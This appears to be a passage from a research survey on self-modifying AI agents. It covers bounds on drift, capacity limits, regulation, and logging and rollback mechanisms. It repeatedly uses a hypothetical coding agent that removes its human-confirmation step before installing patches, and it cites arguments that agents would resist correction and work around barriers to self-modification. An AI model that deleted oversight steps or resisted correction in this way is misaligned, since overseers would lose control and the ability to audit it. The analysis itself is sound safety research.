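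The ceiling of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most that any agent can lose. The exponent comes from discounting, not from errors that cause further errors, as the word "deterioration" might suggest. The original agent gives the distant future so little weight that it can accept a successor that will do terribly then and still be within $\epsilon$ of the best.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound doubles about every 69 steps. It is about 1.5 at step 500 and 51 at step 850, and it reaches its ceiling of 100 after about 920 steps. More short-sighted agents can go wrong much sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound doubles in fewer than 7 steps and reaches its ceiling of 10 after about 67. The same $\epsilon$ is a larger share of that lower ceiling, but cutting it to 0.001 to compensate only delays reaching the ceiling to about step 88.

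An agent can come very close to this bound. In the example that Tětek and colleagues use to prove this, one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent switches to a new policy at every step. The policies all take the good action up to a certain step and the worthless one after it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the change comes after step 917. The loss still to come grows as that point approaches, but a test of current performance would show a perfect score until then.

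### What the worst case leaves open

A worst-case bound gives the largest loss that the assumptions allow, but not how likely that loss is. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do this badly, and that any deterioration might be far slower. Their bound is also an average over possible observations, so an agent can plan to do terribly after a sufficiently rare observation and still count as an ε-optimizer.

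The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves is weaker than it appears because the two agents are held to different requirements. The unmodified ε-optimizer in the comparison stays within $\epsilon$ of the best in every situation it could reach, whereas the self-modifying one need only be within $\epsilon$ at the start. A fixed policy that became useless after step 917 would also meet the weaker requirement and would do just as much harm. Self-modification removes the assurance that an agent that chooses well now will continue to do so.

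How much the loss matters depends on the reason for the discount factor. Someone who cares less about the distant future loses only $\epsilon$. But designers may discount just because planning far ahead is computationally hard, and they would still want the agent to work properly years later.

Several assumptions make the result more pessimistic. No human corrects the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour. The agent can make any modification at any time, and its error can be as large as the limit allows at every step. The model also assumes an endless time horizon, exponential discounting, a cap on utility per step and a clean boundary between the agent and its environment. The lack of human correction may matter most in practice. If a developer restored the original policy every 500 steps, and that policy was within $\epsilon$ of the best each time, the bound in the first example would never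 exceed about 1.5.

### What a fixed utility function permits

Even an agent that fully satisfied the theorem could make any rewrite that served its utility function. Everitt and colleagues assume that this function ignores modifications, so it rates two histories with the same events in the world equally, even if the agent rewrote itself at every step in one and never in the other. They count this as an advantage because the agent can adopt faster code that behaves the same way, as a Gödel machine might. But it also makes the agent indifferent to internal drift. Omohundro expects agents to have strong reasons to rewrite themselves and to get around barriers to doing so, for example by building proxy agents to run the modified computations.

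Protecting a goal can require a large rewrite. Omohundro notes that designers may leave a system's first goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and that the system would have reason to make them explicit before changing itself further. In an agent built on a language model, aims are spread across weights, prompts and notes, so people would find it hard to check whether the explicit version matched what they had approved. A realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility, or to stop learning its utility function, because a later function would differ from the present one. It would resist correction by its designers for the same reason.

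The coding agent could have had a fixed goal all along, such as keeping the company's software secure and running. Asking a human before installing a patch would then have been a means to that goal. If the agent worked out that installing patches at once would serve the goal better, it could delete the confirmation step, and the change would count as harmless under the theorem.

Goal stability would not help the auditor much either. The agent has reason to keep a record of its changes only if the record serves its goal, and a log takes up storage. The auditor also cannot infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. As Everitt and colleagues point out, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. The hasty patch could therefore reflect either a changed goal or the same goal pursued differently.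 Even if the auditor knew that the goal was intact, they would still not know which of the 200 changes removed the confirmation step.

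## The view that change must be kept within set limits

If neither test scores nor an agent's own goals stop it from drifting, its designers can decide beforehand how much it may change. People who hold this view accept that a limit will rule out some useful changes, because it also protects things that no test covers. They differ on what to limit. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, proposes limiting how flexible an agent's models may become, and proves that an agent with no such limit loses a basic guarantee about learning from data. Regulators instead ask manufacturers to describe changes in advance.

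### The utility-learning tension

The paper divides a learner into five parts, any of which it might modify:

- the algorithm, meaning the rules by which it learns, such as the size of its updates;
- the representation, meaning the family of models it can choose from;
- the architecture, meaning how information flows through it, such as the number of layers;
- the substrate, meaning the kind of machine and memory it runs on;
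- the metacognitive part, which decides what modifications to try and which to accept.

The agent modifies itself when it can prove that doing so will immediately increase its utility. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows a similar rule, but it also compares rewriting now with waiting for something better.

A change can improve an agent's fit to the data it has while weakening the reason to expect a similar fit on new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this the utility-learning tension. Suppose an agent has ten noisy measurements. A straight line misses most of them, while a polynomial of degree nine passes through all ten. But the polynomial has also fitted the noise, so it will probably predict an eleventh measurement badly. An agent that is allowed to keep raising the degree can fit any number of measurements perfectly without getting better at predicting new ones.

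### Capacity and the theorem

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of capacity (the range of patterns that a family of models can fit) is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can fit however they are labelled. Rules of the form "yes from $k$ upwards" have a capacity of 1, because some rule fits any single number with either label, but none gives yes for 3 and no for 7. For polynomials in one variable, where a positive value means yes, the capacity is the degree plus one. If a family has a capacity of 100, there are 100 examples that it could fit even with random labels, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence of learning.

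The guarantee at stake concerns how many examples a learner needs. Write $R(h)$ for the true error of a model $h$, meaning its error rate on new data, and $\hat h$ for the model the learner picks from a family $\mathcal H$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any risk of failure $\delta$, some number of examples must be enough to ensure that

$$\Pr\Big[R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h \in \mathcal H} R(h) + \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

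and the same number must be enough wherever the data come from. Learning theorists call this a distribution-free PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct").

Let $\mathcal G$ contain every model in every family that the agent could reach by modifying itself. The theorem is that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if $\mathcal G$ has finite capacity. An earlier version of *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* required only that the capacity of each reachable family stay under a common bound, which is not enough. Suppose every edit leaves the agent with one memorised table of answers. Each family then has one member and zero capacity, but an agent that can move to any table can still fit any data. For the same reason, separate budgets for architecture, tools and memory do not amount to a limit on the whole agent.

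The proof has two halves. If $\mathcal G$ has capacity $K$, then with $n$ examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error of every model in $\mathcal G$ lies within

$$c\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true error, where $c$ is a constant. This holds for all the models at once, so it doesn't matter which edits the agent made or in what order. With enough examples, the model with the lowest measured error in the agent's current family is also close to the best in that family.

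For the other half, suppose $\mathcal G$ can fit some set of $k$ examples however they are labelled. Seeing the labels of half of them gives a learner no information about the rest, because whatever the remaining labels are, some model in $\mathcal G$ fits both them and the labels already seen. The number of examples the learner needs therefore grows with $k$, and if $k$ has no upper limit, no number is enough.

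The other parts of the learner matter mostly through $\mathcal G$. No learning algorithm can make a family of infinite capacity learnable, and moving from one general-purpose computer to another changes only the running time. But a limit can also be too tight, because moving to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can harm learning even when the capacity is 1. To learn a cut-off that could be any whole number, the machine has to store numbers of any size, and with finite memory it will eventually fail to tell two cut-offs apart.

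The paper proves that certain agents will destroy their own ability to learn, and all of these agents have a utility function with a bonus for capacity. The theorem doesn't depend on that bonus, since any rule that permits edits that raise capacity could lead an agent past the boundary. But it doesn't show how often an agent without the bonus would cross it.

### The two-gate rule

The paper turns the theorem into a rule for accepting edits. A new model replaces the old one only if

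$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad\text{and}\quad h_{\text{new}} \in \mathcal G_K.$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the error on a validation set that the agent did not train on, $\tau$ is a margin, and $\mathcal G_K$ is a fixed collection of models with capacity at most $K$. The term $\varepsilon_V$ is the possible gap between measured and true error, from the formula above. It is counted twice because the measured error may be too high for the old model and too low for the new one. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

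Because the gap covers every model in $\mathcal G_K$, the agent may reuse the same validation set. Such reuse caused errors in the simplest gate in the experiments of Gao, Qi and Cui. The designers must fix the collection and the thresholds before they see the validation data. The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot edit the gate, or that every edit to the gate preserves the same capacity limit.

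The margin limits the number of accepted edits, which seems more useful against drift than the capacity limit itself. If an agent starts with an error of 30% and the best model in $\mathcal G_K$ has an error of 10%, a margin of one percentage point allows at most 20 accepted edits. The hypothetical coding agent could not have made its 200 edits with a level score under this rule, because neutral edits fail the first gate. However, the rule does not limit the size of an edit, and one large edit could remove the confirmation step as easily as 200 small ones.

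The rule is also very strict. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent learns from 150 examples, with 35% of the labels flipped, and tries polynomials of rising degree up to 30. The two-gate version has a capacity limit of 31 and uses 60 validation examples. The comparison version accepts any increase in capacity that does not raise the training error. If $c$ were 1, the first gate would require the measured error to fall by about 150 percentage points, which is impossible. The simulation sets $c$ to 0.1, which lowers the requirement to about 15 points plus the margin. Even this allows roughly one accepted edit, because guessing is wrong half the time and the flipped labels keep the best model's error near 35%. The worst-case guarantee also no longer holds with a constant that small, so the simulation illustrates the form of the rule more than the theorem behind it.

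### What a capacity limit leaves free

The theorem protects the ability to learn from data. This is useful in a system that drifts, because someone who noticed the drift could still correct it with enough examples. But a system can still drift when its capacity is limited. For example, a family might contain just two models, one that asks a human before every security patch and one that never asks. Its capacity is 1, yet the two models disagree about every patch. Only the validation gate could stop the agent from switching between them, and only if the validation set contained such patches.

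Some agents meet the theorem's condition almost automatically. Suppose the model is frozen and the agent can edit only an instruction file of 4,000 bytes. The file has 32,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{32{,}000}$ versions of the agent. The capacity of a finite family is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so the capacity here is at most 32,000. The agent therefore meets the condition without any gate, even though it can replace every line of the file. The first gate would also be impractical here, because with $c = 1$, reducing $\varepsilon_V$ to five percentage points would require nearly 13 million validation tasks.

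Large neural networks raise a different doubt, because they routinely generalise well with far more capacity than this theory would allow for their data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that one such network may do well, but an agent that repeatedly expands its capacity accumulates risk that nothing reliably offsets. That is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it, because a guarantee that covers every possible source of data can fail while the agent still learns well from the source it actually has.

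### Limits on each step and limits from the original

A designer who cares about drift could limit distance directly. It then matters a great deal where the measurement starts. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ changes and $d$ a distance between states, and suppose no single change may exceed 0.01. After 200 changes,

$$d(s_0, s_{200}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{200} d(s_{t-1}, s_t) \le 200 \times 0.01 = 2.0.$$

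After 200 changes of size 0.01, the system ends 2.0 from its starting point if every change goes in the same direction. If the changes go in unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions, it ends only about $0.01 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$ away. A limit on each step therefore controls drift only if nothing pushes the steps in the same direction. In a self-modifying system, something often does. For example, if users keep complaining about slow fixes, each complaint makes another small step away from asking for confirmation more likely.

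A limit of 0.5 measured from the original, by contrast, keeps the system within 0.5 of the original however many changes it makes. In the straight-line case, the limit would block the 51st step. The system can still change forever within the limit, and two permitted versions can be as much as 1.0 apart.

A designer can also limit the total length of the path the weights take. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* does this in a second simulation, where training on 500 examples stops once the step sizes (the factors that scale each update to the weights) add up to 2.5. An unrestricted version runs for 50,000 updates, while at the initial step size of 0.01 the limit would take effect after 250. The limit is meant to keep the error on new data close to the error on the training data, but it also bounds how far the weights can move, as long as the gradients have a maximum size.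 Its drawback is that steps back towards the original weights also count towards the limit.

Even a limit measured from the original works only if reviewers keep measuring from the same version. If they approve the current version after every 50 steps and measure from there, the system can reach 2.0 again after three approvals. That may be reasonable if they examine each version afresh, but if they approve it because it passes the usual tests, the limit becomes a per-step limit with larger steps.

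### What each kind of limit holds fixed

| Limit | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The range of patterns the system could ever fit | Which pattern it follows now |
| Distance of outputs from a reference model | Average behaviour on a chosen set of inputs | The internals, and behaviour on rare inputs |
| Distance of weights from the original | The approximate position of the weights | Instructions, memory and tools |
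| Frozen core | The protected files or components | Everything around them |
| List of approved changes | The kinds of change | How far repeated changes of one kind lead |

A limit on outputs comes closest to a limit on behavioural drift. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly penalise a quantity of the form

$$\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

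where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $\pi_t$ the current one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently the two distribute probability over possible outputs for an input $x$. The weakness is the average. Suppose the coding agent once asked for confirmation with a probability of 99% and now does so with a probability of 1%. On those inputs the divergence is about 4.5. If they make up one task in 10,000, they add only 0.00045 to the average, and a limit of 0.01 would not register the change. A limit on the worst input would, but nobody can check every input.

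The distance between weights is easy to calculate but hard to interpret as a measure of how much behaviour has changed. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the network's behaviour, whereas a small change to certain weights can alter an important decision. If an agent edits only its harness, the distance stays at zero no matter what the agent writes into its instructions.

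A frozen core gives its contents the firmest protection. The small language model in He's study stopped losing points once it could no longer change the sentence about answer format. But a rule can lose its effect even if its wording stays the same. If the core requires the agent to consult a human before any risky patch, and an editable note classifies patches from trusted suppliers as not risky, the agent can follow the core to the letter and still apply those patches without asking. Another version of the frozen core keeps the original weights fixed and puts all learning into a removable adapter, which also makes changes easier to undo.

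### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Regulators mostly use the last kind of limit in the table. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI medical devices then on the US market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed an alternative in 2019, and a 2022 statute gave it a legal basis, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This alternative lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

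The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan as part of the device's application, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission. For instance, a manufacturer of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and specify the accuracy that each retrained version must reach. That plan would not cover modifying the software to look for tumours.

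RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this a missed opportunity to improve the devices.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* adds that a system should be treated as new if its intended purpose changes, or if its software architecture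 changes in a way that may affect compliance.

Both regimes leave out much self-modification. The FDA's plans apply to medical devices, and an agent that maintains a company's software would probably not count as high-risk in the EU. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An agent could therefore rewrite itself thousands of times in a laboratory before Article 43 applied to it.

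It would also be hard to write such a plan for an open-ended agent. Nobody could have listed Hope's changes to itself in advance. A provider could describe them loosely, as improvements the agent makes to its own instructions, but that would permit almost anything. Even a specific plan can allow considerable drift. If each retrained version of the fracture software has to match only the version before it, small differences can add up without limit. The plan should therefore also require a comparison with the version that regulators first reviewed.

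The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds record-keeping requirements to these limits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Without such logs, a regulator could hardly tell whether a given change was among those the provider had described, although logging does not itself keep a system within its limits.

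## The view that any change is acceptable if it is recorded and reversible

Some researchers would put no limits on how an agent modifies itself, as long as every change is logged and can be reversed. On this view, an agent becomes dangerous when nobody can explain how it changed or undo the changes. Moving a long way from its original design is not dangerous in itself.

A tight limit on how far an agent's instructions may drift can block an agent that is easy to audit and allow one that is not. Suppose the coding agent has rewritten every line of its instructions but kept each earlier version, with a note on what prompted each edit. The limit would block this agent, even though an auditor could look up when the confirmation step disappeared. If the agent had lost only that step and kept no history, the limit would allow it, but the auditor would have no record to check.

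Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, argues that self-modification in conventional agents is dangerous "precisely because it is invisible and irreversible". Version control offers a model for fixing this, since it lets programmers change any line of a program and restore the old one. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends treating each change an agent keeps as a patch, with a record of its origin, its scope and a way to undo it. It also recommends testing each patch in a separate copy of the system first, rather than relying on the record alone. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, note that production machine learning already has versioned models and rollback. Research on agents is well behind, with only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) exposing any rollback mechanism.

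### An agent rebuilt from its log

Event sourcing is a software design in which a program stores every change and computes its current state from the list, much as a bank can compute a balance from all past deposits and withdrawals. Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, applies it to agents. Each event in the log has an identifier, a type, some content, a time and the name of whatever produced it, and usually points to the event that triggered it. If $e_k$ is the $k$-th event and $s_k$ the state after it, then

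$$s_k = \text{evolve}(s_{k-1}, e_k),$$

so the log alone determines the state at every point. A run goes as follows.

1. An event enters the log, for example when a user sets a goal.
2. The runtime updates the agent's working state, a graph of objects and the links between them.
3. Any "behaviour" whose trigger matches the change fires. A behaviour can be an ordinary function or a routine that calls a language model.
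4. If the behaviour calls a model or a tool, the runtime logs both the request and the response.
5. The results enter the log as new events, which may trigger further behaviours.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so running the agent again would not reproduce what it did. ActiveGraph therefore stores each response under a hash (a short fingerprint) of the complete request. During a replay, it uses the stored response whenever the hash matches instead of calling the model again. A strict replay also reruns the behaviours and stops at the first event that differs from the log, which exposes code that depended on something unrecorded, such as the clock.

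A developer can also fork a run by copying its log up to a chosen event and continuing separately from there. If the developer changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the fork needs new model calls only from step 150 onwards. A comparison of the two runs lists every object and link that differs.

In the worked example, the system researches three companies as possible investments. The run produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a reader can trace each claim in the final memos to the model request that produced it.

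The agent's rules are also part of the logged state, so a change to a rule is another event. An agent could propose a change, fork itself, apply the change in the fork and compare the outcomes. Nakajima says the design makes this possible but does not build or evaluate a self-improving agent. The existing demonstrations are also short. *ESAA* (2026), a similar design for software projects, rebuilt its state correctly from logs of 49 and 86 events. ActiveGraph cannot yet condense its logs, so it has to replay even a million-event log in full.

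### Rebuilding the state and rebuilding the world

*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026), a follow-up, tests these promises more severely. It considers a fork at every possible point in 5,540 public logs from experiments with simulated players, 317,296 points in all. The table shows how many of these points were safe for three purposes.

| Purpose of the fork | Safe | Safe on conditions | Unsafe |
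|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the agent's state | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue from that state | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| Treat the discarded events as if they had never happened | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

An exact rebuild was possible at every point. But 36,251 of the points fell between a request to a model and the model's response, so a restored agent could not tell whether the request had gone through. At another 120,969, the agent could continue only by using the recorded responses instead of repeating the calls.

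All 142,894 failures in the last row come from model calls, which Nakajima counts as irreversible because they cost money and involve an outside service. Few people would mind that a discarded branch had cost a few cents, but the same reasoning applies to an email or a deleted database, where it matters a great deal.

The logs also contained 121 forks that people had made. These copied 16,625 events without a mismatch, but none of the copied portions included an outside call, so they did not test the hard case of carrying a call across a fork without repeating it. A separate demonstration did this for one recorded call, using an offline stand-in for the model.

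Replay can also hide the effect of execution order. If one behaviour sets a value to 1 and another sets it to 2 in response to the same event, the result depends on which runs first. ActiveGraph always uses the same order, so every replay matches the original run and does not show that another order would have produced a different result.

### Accepting only edits that can be undone

*EvoUndo* applies the requirement earlier, before an edit becomes permanent. An edited state often does not contain what the edit replaced. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the harness then contains only the 60, so the system can undo the edit only if it saved the 30. If there was no limit before the edit, the system must have recorded that, and undoing the edit means deleting the setting.

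Each proposal therefore contains the edit $m$, a program $w$ that saves old values, a recovery program $u$, and a declaration of which parts of the harness the edit affects. The system tests the proposal with a round trip from a starting state $s$.

1. Run $w$ on $s$ to save the values that recovery will need.
2. Apply the edit to get $m(s)$, and keep a receipt $r$ for anything it opens, such as a network connection.
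3. Reject the proposal if the edit changed anything it did not declare.
4. Run the recovery program to get $\hat s = u(m(s), w(s), r)$.
5. Check that $\hat s$ matches $s$, ignoring details such as timestamps.

Undoing an edit successfully once is weak evidence that it can be undone later, because the harness may have changed by then. In the main experiment, a proposal had to succeed from all 10 development states, whose results the model could see, and from at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden groups. One hidden group contained structures unlike those in the development states.

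A language model wrote one edit for each of 600 tasks, and 478 of the edits did what the task required. An ordinary test of usefulness would have accepted all 478, but 197 of them (41%) failed the recovery test. Results varied widely by type of edit. The model produced a useful, reversible edit in 96 of 100 configuration tasks, but in only 1 of 100 tasks about middleware, the ordered chain of components that each request passes through.

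Most of these failures came from the limited set of undo operations available. With the original set, none of the 197 were repaired in up to four attempts with standard feedback, although 38 were repaired with more detailed feedback. With a larger set that included operations for files, ordered lists and event listeners, the model gpt-oss-120b repaired 180, bringing the total to 461 of the 478 useful edits. On a sample of 48 edits that needed the larger set, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, repaired 18, compared with 47 for gpt-oss-120b.

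Testing edits on more development states let through fewer faulty edits but also fewer good ones. On 300 fresh tasks, 179 edits passed a test with two development states, but 30 of those failed on a hidden set of 100. With 20 development states, none of the accepted edits failed the hidden test, but the number that passed both tests fell from 149 to 105.

*EvoUndo* also reports a comparison that favours a simpler method. The harness receives an edit and then a later, legitimate change, and the task is to undo only the edit. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases because it also erased the later change. A "scoped" snapshot, which saves only the values the edit touched, succeeded in all 300 cases when the later change was in a different part of the harness, compared with 243 for *EvoUndo*. When both changes were in the same part, the scoped snapshot succeeded in 159 cases and *EvoUndo*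 in 131. *EvoUndo* never succeeded where the scoped snapshot failed. Its recovery programs may still be useful for state that a system cannot simply copy back, but the experiments do not show this.

The same-part result is worrying for the coding agent because most of its 200 changes went into its instructions or its memory, where they probably overlapped. A single later change to the same part made the better method fail in nearly half the cases.

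### Removable adapters

Changes to weights look harder to undo, because each weight contributes to many behaviours. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) proposes freezing the original weights and storing everything learned later in a removable part. The model's output is then $f(x;\theta,\phi)$, where $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights and $\phi$ for the removable part. A common choice for $\phi$ is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. Unloading it leaves exactly the original model, $f(x;\theta,\emptyset)$.

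Konduru calls an adaptation structurally irreversible if no general procedure can restore the original behaviour without a checkpoint or retraining. To measure how far a rollback succeeds, Konduru defines a recoverability factor,

$$RF = 1 - \frac{D(\text{original},\ \text{recovered})}{D(\text{original},\ \text{adapted})},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the models' outputs, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. If adaptation moves the model by 2.0 and the rollback leaves it 0.5 away, the factor is 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Konduru gives these as the limits, but a rollback that made things worse would produce a negative number.

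The experiments used two Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Unloading the removable part gave a factor of 1 and left a divergence below one millionth. Overwriting the core weights gave a factor of 0. The weakest direct change to the weights left divergences of 0.17 in the smaller model and 0.36 in the larger, and the strongest left about 15 in both.

The contrast between 1 and 0 is less informative than it looks. The factor for overwritten weights is 0 because nothing was restored. The "recovered" model was still the adapted model, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 by definition. The 0 is also inconsistent with a separate comparison in the paper, in which overwritten weights have a recoverability of 30% and 40% in the same two models, and 10% in a 7-billion-parameter model that the description of the experiments omits. The paper also reports a Jensen–Shannon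 divergence of 9.63, although the maximum possible value is about 0.69.

Konduru also offers a lemma that if training overwrites the weights and nobody has kept an exact copy, recovering the original behaviour means searching a vast space of possible weights, with no guarantee of success. This is plausible, though the paper only sketches a proof, and the conclusion depends mostly on the missing copy. The frozen core is itself a copy of the original, so the experiment compares a model that still has its old weights with one that does not. Another of Konduru's results implies that the overwritten model would also score 1 if someone had kept a checkpoint.

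Developers routinely save checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 gigabytes, so saving one for each of 200 changes would take 1.2 terabytes. That much storage is affordable, but a model a hundred times larger would need 120 terabytes, which would give its developer a reason to keep fewer checkpoints.

A training log can fill the gaps between checkpoints. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) records the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates, so that the same software on the same type of hardware can repeat the training from a checkpoint and reach the same weights. Running training backwards from the final weights is much harder. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) explains that common training methods repeatedly shrink a running total of past updates, and rounding removes its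 last digits each time. Reversing the calculation magnifies these errors, so it ends far from the starting weights unless the system has stored the lost digits.

It may well be impossible to recover the earlier weights from the final weights alone, but whether that matters depends largely on what people saved. An adapter still has a practical advantage, because it makes the original weights hard to lose by accident. But if the agent has trained one adapter 200 times, unloading it removes all 200 changes, and returning to the state before change 120 still requires a copy of the adapter saved at that point.

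### What a rollback cannot restore

Suppose the auditor finds that change 120 removed the confirmation step, and that the 80 changes after it were mostly improvements. Reverting to change 119 would discard those improvements. Removing only change 120 would keep them, if the system can separate it from later edits to the same file. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends preserving unaffected capabilities where possible, but warns that gaps in the record reduce confidence in any recovery.

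It is also easy to restore too little. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback must cover search indexes, software dependencies and presets derived from the changed material, as well as the visible memory or code. Deleting a bad note achieves little if a search index still returns its text. Even a thorough rollback may leave some of the changed behaviour in place, which is the hysteresis that Tallam describes. A restored component may also no longer suit its surroundings. Qin and colleagues note that an old version of a robot's skill was trained for an environment that may since have changed.

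An agent's actions on outside systems are harder to reverse. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that saves a file's old contents before an agent overwrites it. Rewinding the agent restores those files and adds a marker to its log without erasing the record of what happened. But rewinding cannot recall a web request or code that the agent has already sent to another server. By default, the runtime therefore requires a review before any tool call that it can neither undo nor confine in advance.

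A rollback can cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent restored to a point before a payment may write a slightly different request and pay again. To prevent this, the system has to record the payment as irreversible and reuse its result.

The records must survive as well. In L3M, only the harness can write an agent's log, which stops the agent from editing its own history, but the saved file contents last only until a routine storage clean-up. *EvoUndo* recommends a time limit on keeping saved values, along with encryption and redaction. These precautions are sensible for private data, but they can make a change irreversible if nobody questions it soon enough.

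Someone also has to notice that a rollback is needed. In Qin and colleagues' robot simulations, a detector for drops in performance caught nine of twelve deliberately worsened modules. It would have detected nothing in the coding agent, whose test scores never fell.

Even a complete log does not show why a change altered behaviour. ActiveGraph's pointer to a cause identifies the event that triggered a model call, but not the note in the prompt that led to the decision. A replay reuses the recorded reply, so it would reproduce the decision without explaining it.

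The auditor can fork the agent, delete one note, run it again from that point and see whether it now asks for confirmation. But the fork calls the model again, so the answer may vary from run to run. If two notes were each enough to remove the confirmation step, deleting only one would not bring it back. If the edit was to the weights, the log may identify the training run responsible, but the auditor would still have millions of changed numbers to interpret.

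## Does steady performance hold the internals in place?

A steady test score is not good evidence that little has changed inside a neural network, because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Training can move a network from one setting to another while its score stays level. It is less clear how far and how fast this happens, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary training, not from systems that modify themselves.

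### Two weights with the same product

Take a network that multiplies its input $x$ by one weight, $u$, and the result by another, $w$, so that its output is $w \cdot u \cdot x$. Its task is to return the input unchanged. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 does this perfectly, including $(w, u) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. No test of behaviour can tell these two networks apart, yet the distance between them is

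$$\sqrt{(10-1)^2 + (0.1-1)^2} = \sqrt{81.81} \approx 9.04.$$

The pair $(100, 0.01)$ works as well as $(1, 1)$ and is about 99 away from it. The set of all weight settings that perform a task equally well is called the solution manifold. Here it is the curve $wu = 1$, which extends to infinity, so the weights can move any distance along it without changing performance.

Developers often add a penalty on large weights, such as $\frac{\gamma}{2}(w^2 + u^2)$ with a small $\gamma$. The sum of squares is 2 for the pair $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 for $(10, 0.1)$, so training now strongly favours the first. Among pairs with a product of 1, only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ have the smallest sum of squares, and the network cannot move from one to the other without doing worse on the way. The penalty therefore stops the weights of this tiny network from drifting. (It also makes the best weights slightly smaller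 than 1, which does not affect the argument.)

The freedom returns when the network has more hidden units, the neurons between input and output. With two of them, the output is $(w_1u_1 + w_2u_2)\,x$. If $w$ and $u$ are both $(1, 0)$, only the first unit contributes to the output. If both are $(0, 1)$, only the second does, but the output and the penalty are the same. They are also the same if both are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ for any angle $\theta$, so the network can move smoothly from one solution to the other. Along this path, its four weights are never more than about 2.8 from where they started. But after a quarter turn, the weight vector is orthogonal to the original, and the first unit no longer contributes to the output.

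Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* that rotation leaves the similarities between a network's responses to different inputs unchanged. Two inputs that produced similar responses before the rotation still do, even if every neuron now responds to different things. Most practical networks are nonlinear, so rotating their hidden units would usually change the output. Their internals can still change in other ways that preserve the output, such as swapping neurons, and in ways that preserve it only approximately, which are harder to describe.

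### Drift in the brain

Neuroscientists have observed something similar in animals, which they call representational drift. The neurons that respond to a given smell, place or movement gradually change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues review reports of it in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. They count only changes that accumulate as drift, so a neuron whose response varies from hour to hour around a fixed average has not drifted.

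Drift is fastest in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, and slower in regions more directly involved in sensing or movement. Researchers can often still read the same information from a large population of neurons after many of them have changed their responses.

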